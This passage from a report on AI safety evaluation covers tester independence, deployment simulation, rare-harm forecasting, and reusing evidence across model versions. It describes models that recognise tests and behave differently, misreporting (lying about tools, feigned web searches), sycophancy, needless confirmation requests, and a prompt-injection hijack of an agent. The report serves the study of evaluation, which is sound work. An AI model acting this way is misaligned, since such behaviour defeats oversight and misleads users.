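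Those percentages amount to about four and five people. With counts this small, a rough 95% interval for AI's effect runs from cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters to nearly tripling it. The trial would have needed about 640 participants, roughly four times as many as it had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the success rate.

Almost everyone in both groups failed, which showed that access to these models did not make the whole procedure easy. The trial did not settle whether AI gave a smaller advantage that might matter if many people tried. It also could not show how much newer models would help, or how much the same models would help someone with laboratory training. Counting only the people who finished everything also ignores how far the others got, and AI could help with some tasks without helping enough to complete them all. That would fit the British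 government's summary of AISI's work. According to the summary, AI was already helping non-experts succeed at some laboratory work they could not do before.

Even with these limits, the trial is better evidence about severity than scores on tests of scientific knowledge. AISI found that models outperform researchers with doctorates on such tests, and someone who had seen only those scores might have expected most of the novices with AI to succeed.

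### Why independence matters, and what weakens it

A sceptic has good reason to find a reassuring result more persuasive from an outsider than from the developer. Suppose she thinks that if a system were harmful, its developer would still have a 60% chance of publishing a reassuring result, perhaps by choosing easy tests or omitting bad results, while an outsider would have only a 20% chance. If the system were safe, either would publish a reassuring result 90% of the time. If she starts with a 50% belief that the system is harmful, a reassuring result from the developer would lower it to 40%, while one from the outsider would instead lower it to 18%. Someone who already trusted the developer would gain less from the outsider's result, mainly the benefit of a different method.

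Several features of outside testing can push that 20% upwards, including payment. OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors and never makes it depend on the result, but a tester who hopes for another contract still has a reason to be lenient. Some assessors decline the money. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR does not accept compensation for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Declining payment removes the financial motive, but the assessor still depends on the developer, which can withdraw access.

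Testers who have only a short time with a model are more likely to find nothing wrong, even if they are completely honest. In AISI's Zero Energy test, half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs took longer than about 43 hours. If AISI had allowed only a day for each run, it would have missed at least half of the successes and might have concluded that the model was much less dangerous.

Limits on publication make it harder for readers to check a result. From August to October 2026, METR studied how quickly Anthropic was improving its models, using internal data and interviews with staff. It concluded that the pace had roughly doubled, though the true factor could be from 1.3 to 3. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7, and METR's was higher because METR could include models that were not yet public. But *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed most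 of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the omitted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Readers still benefited from having METR's reading of the data to rely on instead of Anthropic's, though they could not reach their own judgement.

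The developer also usually chooses the tester and decides what the tester may examine. Even a respected tester may be a weaker safeguard than it appears if the developer sets the questions. For example, METR proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour at OpenAI, and the two agreed to begin with one large training run.

### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. These evaluators could follow a model through training and ask staff about decisions that a test of the finished model would never reveal.

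The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm that already ran a joint business group with it. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's requirement, described in Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, that evaluators not depend on it financially or operationally.

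The arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, is much closer to the original promise. Six METR employees received desks, company hardware and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Even METR's other researchers who work with Anthropic cannot see what the six are doing. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the terms followed negotiations in which both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

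OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The terms differ considerably between evaluators:

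| Evaluator and developer | What the evaluator can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Its findings, without a veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
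| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, over four months | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and OpenAI's alignment evaluations, over six weeks | Nothing about results from models that OpenAI only uses internally |

Conversations with staff are particularly disputed. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the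 company's internal messages. She argued that these conversations help evaluators find out what they have overlooked.

OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance. But thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers the main purpose of an embedded evaluator. He also quotes Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed. Balesni recalled watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise.

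The OpenAI agreements do not give outsiders employee-level access, but they allow research that outsiders could not do before. Apollo's findings about models in internal use could be valuable even if its access is narrow. A sceptic should give more weight to a METR report that finds no problems at Anthropic than to a similar report from an evaluator whom the developer can deny access to the relevant staff, provided METR can also explain what the redactions removed.

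### Research that needs a public release

After a release, researchers can study the product that people use without being selected by the developer, and for as long as they like. Anyone who doubts a result can try to reproduce it. Researchers also gain some freedom to publish. One of the contract excerpts that OpenAI released exempts noncommercial research from its confidentiality rules if the results come from a version that is generally available to the public.

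The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) studied ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer on a user's behalf. The team used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the public release and found two new security flaws. The flaws at first seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections, but the team later combined them with a method of hijacking the agent through the material it reads. The full attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). It could have let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in.

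CAISI might have found the same attack before the release if it had had longer access, but other research can only be done once people are using a system. Kaur, for example, wants a large public collection of real attempts to misuse AI systems, so that evaluators can check whether their attacks resemble those of actual criminals. She considers this more urgent than enlarging the existing test sets.

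## Predicting behaviour in use from tests before release

A developer's decision to release a model depends on how often the model will misbehave in use. That rate can be much higher or lower than the rate measured in tests before release.

### Why test results may not carry over to use

The harm rate in use is an average over the situations in which people use a system, weighted by how common each one is. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 20% of its answers about combining medicines and in 0.1% of its other answers. If half the questions in a test are about combining medicines, about 10% of the answers will be dangerous. If only 1% of real questions are about this, the rate in use will be about 0.3%. Testers have good reason to include many difficult questions, because they would learn little from 10,000 requests for recipes. A developer that knows how common each kind of question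 is in use can correct for the difference.

Reweighting a test's results cannot correct for a kind of harm that the test leaves out. OpenAI's launch tests for the GPT-4o update did not measure sycophancy, so no reweighting of their results could have predicted it.

People change what they use AI systems for, as they did when they began to ask ChatGPT for personal advice. Test results weighted to match last month's conversations exactly could therefore still give a wrong prediction for a new model. The release itself can change usage, for example when people bring more ambitious tasks to a more capable model.

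### Evaluation awareness

A test with the right mix of questions can still mislead if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently. Suppose a harmful model has a 5% chance of passing a test that a safe model always passes. A pass then lowers an evaluator's belief that the model is harmful from 50% to about 5%. Now suppose the harmful model has an 80% chance of recognising the test, and always behaves well when it does. Its chance of passing rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 81%, and a pass lowers the evaluator's belief only to about 45%. More prompts in the same style would barely help, because the model would probably recognise those too. Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is, for instance if it attacks a computer more readily because it recognises that the computer is simulated.

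In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI measured how well GPT-5.2 could recognise tests. It gave transcripts to a separate instance of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The model labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users informally testing the model or asking for help with school assignments.

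This shows that the model could recognise a test when asked, but it may not have considered whether it was being tested while taking one. OpenAI therefore also searched the model's written reasoning. The model explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment test transcripts, depending on the type of test, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. These figures cover only one model, and they would understate awareness in a model that left such thoughts out of its written reasoning.

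### Replaying real conversations

In June 2026 OpenAI announced deployment simulation, a method of forecasting a new model's behaviour. The developer takes a random sample of recent conversations with an older model, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the new model write the next reply.

An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked, and the developer adds any important ones to its list. Another model grades every reply against a fixed description of each kind. The share of replies that match a description is the forecast for that kind of misbehaviour. If the model is released, the developer applies the same graders to real conversations and checks how accurate the forecast was.

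OpenAI tried this on four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including sexual content, encouragement of emotional dependence and lying about tools. The sample included only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. Someone planning a crime might well choose a temporary chat, so the sample may underrepresent deliberate misuse.

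GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of its own replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. But this was an easy case, because GPT-5.2 had written the earlier replies itself. Before a release, the new model has to continue conversations in which another model wrote the earlier replies, and it might detect the difference.

OpenAI compared its forecasts with two simpler ones. The first came from its existing Challenging Prompts tests, which reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave. For the second, OpenAI assumed that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

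In the 13 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six cases that Challenging Prompts got wrong concerned extremist content, where those tests had found no failures in any model and so could not predict a change. A developer can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5 or more. Across all 27 comparable cases, the simulation's advantage was much smaller, with 20 correct predictions to 16 for Challenging Prompts.

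The simulation also predicts how often each fault will occur. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 6.7. This is accurate enough to distinguish common faults from rare ones, but not to reliably show whether a fault has become 20% more common.

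### Where the forecasts failed

OpenAI's main hypothesis was that the simulation would predict GPT-5.4's rates better than assuming that nothing would change. The results did not support this. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score across all 20 was slightly worse. The table shows three of its successes and three of its failures, in cases per 100,000 replies.

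| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Many rates barely changed between the two models, and for those it was hard to improve on the assumption of no change. The simulation had the smaller error in only three of the nine categories where the rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5, but in eight of the other eleven. It is therefore more useful for warning of large changes than for improving on the earlier model's rates in general.

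The simulation made its worst error on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Reusing GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

To find the cause of such errors, OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to replay GPT-5.4's own conversations. Since the model and the conversations were the same, any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from how OpenAI ran the replay. That difference explained most of the largest errors, and without it the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI suspects the main problem was generating the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, which it has since fixed. That is encouraging, but only forecasts for later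 models can show whether the fix worked.

Calculator hacking is also OpenAI's best evidence that the method can discover new faults. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and OpenAI found that an audit of simulated conversations would have caught it before release. But OpenAI ran this audit afterwards, and the behaviour was fairly common, so the example is little evidence of whether an audit would catch a rarer fault. After GPT-5.4's release, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. Even if such an audit never misses a fault that appears at least ten times, this result rules out only new faults that occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 conversations.

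OpenAI's announcement describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, which normally means that researchers filed them before the events they predict. According to the paper, OpenAI filed forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and filed new ones on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the results until 21 April, so they could not have adjusted the forecasts to match. But a developer deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the March forecasts, which were not significantly better than either of the simpler methods. The April forecasts appeared to clearly beat Challenging Prompts, but OpenAI then corrected an error that had made Challenging Prompts look worse than it was. After the correction, the advantage was barely significant, and OpenAI does not treat it as confirmation.

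Replaying conversations is harder when the model uses tools. A programming agent's next step depends on what its last command returned, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast. OpenAI instead had another model imitate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 records of its own employees' work. It gave the imitating model the original record, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past responses and read-only access to network services. A judge comparing a real and an imitated record mistook the imitation for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model lacked this help, the rate was 11.6%.

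However realistic the replay, ordinary work contains few unusual assignments like the security task that AISI gave GPT-6 Astra.

### Who has the data

Outside researchers can try the same method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish what they wrote. OpenAI replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5-series models. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when OpenAI used its own recent data. They were right about which of two models would behave better in 63.9% of comparisons, while guessing would have been right in half.

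Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full reasoning, which a grader may need to tell whether the model knew a statement was false. Without the reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, although OpenAI could not rule out chance.

An outsider could therefore use WildChat to learn roughly which faults will be common, but the developer can make better forecasts. Only the developer can check either set of forecasts against the real rates, because outsiders don't have the conversations from after the release. Outsiders may be even further behind in forecasting the behaviour of programming agents, since WildChat consists of ordinary chats. It is also unclear how well WildChat works for other companies' models, because it comes from ChatGPT users. An organisation can record its own use of a model, as AISI did with its staff's Claude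 Code sessions, but those records will reflect only that organisation's work.

Developers could narrow this gap without publishing any conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that developers publish their forecasts and the later results in each model's safety documents. Outsiders would still have to trust the developer's measurements, but they could see how often its forecasts had been wrong.

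No outside team seems to have replicated OpenAI's results, though other companies also use simulation before release. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer service agents on simulated conversations, which have exposed failed tool calls before customers encountered them. Nubank uses the simulation to choose which versions to try with real customers and does not expect it to reproduce customers' behaviour perfectly. Its experience supports the general idea of testing in simulation but doesn't show how accurate OpenAI's forecasts are.

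### Forecasting rarer harms

OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At 100 million messages a day, a harm at that rate would occur 500 times daily. Forecasting rarer behaviour requires extrapolation or a more efficient search.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to extrapolate from a test that produced no failures. A language model can give a different answer each time it receives the same prompt, so even a prompt that it normally refuses has some probability *p* of producing a harmful answer. The method estimates *p* for every prompt in the test and examines how quickly it rises among the prompts with the highest values.

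To do this, Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which is higher for more dangerous prompts. Let *S*(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Among the highest scores, they often found an approximately straight line:

ln *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. One prompt in *n* should then score above

ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*) / *a*

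where *a* is negative. Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 produces a harmful answer once in a million tries, and the most dangerous in 1,000 does so once in 10,000. The number of zeros has fallen by a third, from six to four. The formula implies that it will fall by a third again with each tenfold increase in prompts. The most dangerous prompt in 10,000 would succeed about once in 460 tries, and the most dangerous in a million about once in 15. A developer could get this warning from 1,000 prompts without having seen a single harmful answer.

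Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In most of these experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because this takes much less work than generating and grading thousands of answers. They drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, and did not study what happens when users or attackers change their prompts.

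Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found worse results on real users' messages. For WildChat prompts labelled toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Their analysis suggests that the probabilities may rise faster among rare prompts than the straight line predicts, or that real use may include a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks. If such prompts work in a completely different way, the ordinary ones contain no information about them, so no method of extrapolation will help.

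Schwarzer and Niekum instead propose training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst failures less likely. However, the training needs a large set of prompts and can directly correct errors only on the kinds of prompts in that set.

Underestimating a rare harm is usually worse for a developer than overestimating it by the same factor. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to score such estimates that can penalise the two errors differently. OpenAI's main comparison used a standard score based on the probability each forecast gave the observed counts, with no adjustable penalty for forecasts that were too low.

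Other researchers have reduced the computation needed to measure rare answers directly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) began by showing that testing each request only once can miss many that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. When they gave the model Llama-3.1-8B each of 313 harmful requests once, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. After 10,000 tries per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

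To estimate the rate of rare harmful answers with fewer trials, Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity so that it gives such answers more often, then correct for the alteration. For example, if the altered model answers harmfully one time in ten, and each of those answers is 1,000 times less likely from the original model, the original model's rate is about 1 in 10,000. They could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. But the method requires access to the model's weights, which outside researchers usually don't have for commercial models.

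Angell and colleagues also found that small changes in wording can greatly change the chance that a model answers a harmful request. The model Phi-4 had an estimated 5 in a trillion chance of answering one request for ways to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. For the most dangerous of 25 rewordings with the same meaning, the chance was 1.5 in 1,000. An accurate estimate for one prompt can therefore be almost useless for predicting what happens when many people ask the same thing in their own words. Estimates from some of the rewordings did predict the highest risk among the rest. But the researchers divided the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could be in both groups, which made the task easier than predicting answers to new requests.

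*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes how outsiders can estimate the probability of rare results without access to a model's weights. The method generates random prompts, keeps those with the worst results, generates similar prompts and repeats the process. If each round keeps the worst tenth, results that only appear after four rounds have a probability of about 1 in 10,000 among the original random prompts. The researchers used as few as 200 trials to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced extremely long answers. They warn against reading the probabilities as rates in use, because the prompts come from a mathematical procedure and not from users, but the probabilities can help compare models under the same conditions.

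Some recent methods offer mathematical guarantees as well as estimates. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search for harmful answers to a single prompt and add up the probabilities of those they find. The total is the minimum probability that the model will answer that prompt harmfully. If they find three different answers with probabilities of 1, 2 and 4 in a million, the minimum is 7 in a million, provided the classifier correctly judged all three to be harmful. A low total doesn't prove that the model is safe, because the search may have missed other harmful answers.

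Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, instead predict how many answers a model can give to a prompt before one is unsafe. A developer could require that, for 90% of future prompts, the first unsafe answer come no earlier than predicted. The guarantee holds even if each answer depends on the previous ones, but it assumes that future prompts come from the same mix as those in the test. It also applies to prompts as a whole, so the most dangerous prompts could all be among the other 10%.

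## When evidence about one version applies to the next

Every result about an AI system, whether from testing or use, describes one version of the system in one setting. Developers keep changing their systems by retraining the model, connecting it to new tools, adjusting the filters around it or opening it to new customers. After each change, someone has to decide how much of the old evidence still applies.

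### What different changes do to the evidence

After a developer retrains a model, the old harm rate is only a guess at the new one. OpenAI tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the rates of 11 of them changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

New tools can make old evidence irrelevant to a particular harm. A chatbot that only writes text cannot delete a customer's files, so a billion conversations without a deletion place no limit on how often it will delete files once it can run commands on the customer's computer.

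Changing a model's safeguards affects some evidence much more than other evidence. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra with its classifiers switched off, so the result would still apply if OpenAI replaced the classifiers. Anthropic's finding of no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models depends on the safeguards in place at the time, so it would be a poor guide to what attackers would do if Anthropic relaxed them.

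The harm rate can also change when the system stays the same but users ask different questions. If questions about combining medicines grew from 1% to 5% of what people ask the chatbot in the earlier example, its overall rate of dangerous advice would rise from 0.3% to about 1.1%. A developer can calculate this rise in advance from tests that measured these questions separately from the rest, but not from usage records that contain only the overall rate.

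When a model is updated, usage records generally lose more of their value than tests do, because researchers can run a test again. The old test result is no more valid for the new version than the old usage record is, but researchers can reuse the questions, simulated networks and grading rules, usually without harming anyone. A new usage record requires people to use the new version and bear any harm it does. If a chatbot is popular, its developer can collect a new record of common harms within days. But if a harm takes 60 days to appear and the developer updates the model every month, no version will ever have a complete record.

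Tests also become less informative as models change. AISI had to build a harder network after Claude Mythos Preview completed the first one, and a new model may recognise a test that its predecessor did not. Some external research, such as METR's months of work inside Anthropic, takes too long to repeat for every update.

Part of a usage record still applies after the model changes, because old conversations show what people ask for. OpenAI relied on this when it replayed old conversations with new models. Even the old harm rates were useful forecasts of GPT-5.4's rates, except where behaviour had changed a lot.

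### How many miles a claim needs

Researchers have used self-driving cars to work out much of the mathematics of applying evidence about one version of a system to the next. Cars are a convenient case because exposure is easy to measure in miles and deaths rarely go unnoticed.

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety with no other evidence. In 2013, about 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence, because the fleets of the time would have needed decades or even centuries to drive the distances required.

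Waymo's fleet has since reached this scale. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and were adding about 50 million each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). But the calculation assumes that neither the car nor the driving conditions change. At 50 million miles a quarter, a single version of Waymo's software would need more than 16 months to accumulate 275 million miles.

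Some versions last only weeks. Most of Waymo's cars ran the software that caused the school bus fault for about eight weeks, and the fleet drove roughly 16 million miles in that time. Even if nobody died in those miles, they would show only that the death rate was below about 19 per 100 million miles, which is about 17 times the human rate.

Whether evidence carries over depends on the city as well as the software. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often per mile than human drivers overall, but 4% more often in Austin, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Chance affects a figure for one city more than the overall figure, but anyone who applied the overall figure to Austin would have expected a large advantage that the researchers did not find there.

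The calculation is still useful as a best case. In a December 2025 mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher who had worked on the problem argued that a claim that fails even when nothing changes is far too optimistic. He also thought it unrealistic to judge a car by its mileage alone, since nobody would build one without precautions that justify some confidence before it reaches the road.

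### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian methods can use that earlier confidence, but they normally require a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible death rate. Nobody can justify a prior in that much detail, and when no deaths have occurred, the details can determine the answer.

Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem. The assessor states only the beliefs she can defend, then uses whichever prior distribution consistent with them gives the least support to the claim. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to self-driving cars.

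In the main example, the developer aims for a car 100 times safer than a human driver. Before any road testing, the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets this goal, perhaps because simple, well-verified safety systems back up its driving software. She has no view on how unsafe the car would be if it missed the goal.

The least favourable belief puts the remaining 10% on a car just slightly deadlier than a human driver. A car ten times deadlier would be very unlikely to drive 69 million miles without a death, so a clean record would almost rule it out. A car only slightly deadlier has a 47% chance of the same record, so the record reduces the doubt much less.

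Let θ be the prior confidence that the car meets the goal, ε the death rate per mile at the goal, and *p* the human death rate. After *n* miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

If the assessor starts with a prior confidence θ of 90%, her confidence reaches 95% after 69 million miles, a quarter of the distance required without any prior evidence. If θ is only 10%, it takes 476 million miles. The required distance therefore depends heavily on her prior confidence, and she can't use the method to check whether that confidence is justified.

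It also never supports a claim stronger than the goal. If she has no view on whether the car is 1,000 times safer than a human driver, no amount of clean driving will establish that it is. The least favourable belief also depends on the question, so an assessor has to work it out separately for each claim. Zhao and colleagues show that the least favourable belief for estimating the average death rate can be too optimistic for judging whether the rate is below a limit.

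### A second city or a new version

Suppose that a car has driven the 69 million clean miles and the developer now moves it to a second city or replaces its software. The assessor has some confidence that the change did not make the car more dangerous. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more clean miles she needs before she can again be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver:

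| Confidence that the change did no harm | Further clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

With 80% confidence that the change did not make the car less safe, the least favourable belief gives a 70% chance that the car meets the goal both before and after the change, and a 10% chance that it is slightly deadlier than a human driver throughout. The remaining 20% is the chance that the old version was almost perfect and the new one is slightly deadlier than a human driver. The old version's clean record is evidence against a car that was dangerous throughout, but not against one that became dangerous with the change, because an almost perfect old version would also have had a clean record.

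This is why the old record helps so little. By the paper's formula, it raises the assessor's confidence in the new version from 70% to only about 74%. Her confidence can't rise above about 77% until the new version starts driving, however many miles the old version drives. Without the old record, she would need about 194 million miles in the new version. The old version's 69 million miles reduce that by roughly 20 million.

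The new version needs more miles than the original did because she was 90% confident in the original from the start, based on evidence about its design. If she could justify the same confidence in the new version directly, 69 million miles would be enough again.

Tests before release can raise confidence that a change did no harm. Raising it from 80% to 99% would reduce the driving needed by about 150 million miles. But 99% is hard to justify from experience alone. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 300 past updates, none of them harmful, to claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of its updates make the system worse. Some updates do cause harm, as OpenAI's sycophantic update and Waymo's August release did.

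Steady improvement across past versions doesn't guarantee that the next version will be better. Human supervisors took over from self-driving test cars less and less often for years, but Zhao and colleagues argue that the latest update may have broken the trend, and that nobody will notice until the next failure. Takeovers are also a poor measure of danger, because supervisors sometimes intervene needlessly and sometimes miss a hazard.

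Repairing a fault creates the same difficulty. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that if a car kills someone and its developer redesigns it, the data on deaths may become obsolete. Waymo was right to correct its software after the school bus violations, but the correction produced a new version with no record of its own.

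*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) reports a similar result for a car that has driven through a winter and now has to drive in summer, with its software unchanged. Difficult situations make up 14% of the winter's driving and 9% of the summer's, so the paper's assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. She is also 80% confident, for each season separately, that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 situations.

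She wants to know whether the car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 summer situations, and she has already seen 200 without a failure. Based on the summer evidence alone, her confidence is 0.844. Adding 1,000 winter situations without a failure raises it only to 0.899, about as much as 120 more summer ones would. Further winter driving would add little, because she would still be unsure how the seasons compare. These figures are approximate. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues omit the proof, and the formula for a single setting gives about 0.83 instead of 0.844. Even so, their example shows that old evidence can be useful even when it counts for much less than new evidence.

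### Errors in the record

These calculations assume that the record is correct. If a log missed half of all fatal failures, the original car would need 138 million miles with no logged fatal failure instead of 69 million. If the log doesn't identify the software version, the assessor can't tell which miles belong to the car she is judging. David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, has warned that crash data collection is not currently good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

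Some claims can hold despite a large error. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, after a 32% correction for injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be roughly 75%. A claim about deaths is more sensitive to error because it depends on very few events.

Missing detail in a log can matter as much as missing events. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that checks each of a car's planned movements and can intervene. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly, but some logs record only that it failed.

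Not knowing the type of failure has no effect while the monitor makes no mistakes, but after one failure it can make the assessor far too optimistic. In one example, the monitor fails after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who doesn't know the type of failure concludes that roughly 10 billion more correct decisions would restore her confidence. One who knows the type, and has evidence that even good monitors occasionally make each kind of mistake, needs about 10 trillion.

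Without that evidence, no number would be enough, because the least favourable belief would be that a good monitor never makes the kind of mistake she saw. Under that belief, the mistake would prove that this monitor was not good. The targets in these examples are illustrative and much stricter than most AI systems could meet. Salako and Muhammad also assume that every log entry is correct and that the software does not change.

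They also find that a long clean record can mislead. A car may go months without failing because conditions stayed easy, for instance because it never snowed. If the assessor suspects that failures cluster in this way, her worst-case confidence in the car first rises as the clean record grows, but eventually falls, because an unreliable car could also go a long time without failing in easy conditions.

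### Knowledge that loses value as models improve

Developers also learn general methods for making models safe, such as ways to train them and inspect their internal workings. These methods may stay useful longer than a usage record, but a method that works on today's model may fail on a much more capable one.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, includes this loss in an economic model of AI development. A developer's stock of safety knowledge, *S*, multiplies the risk of catastrophe at any moment by e⁻ˢ, so more knowledge means less risk. The stock changes each month by

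knowledge gained from research − *d* × *S* × capability gained

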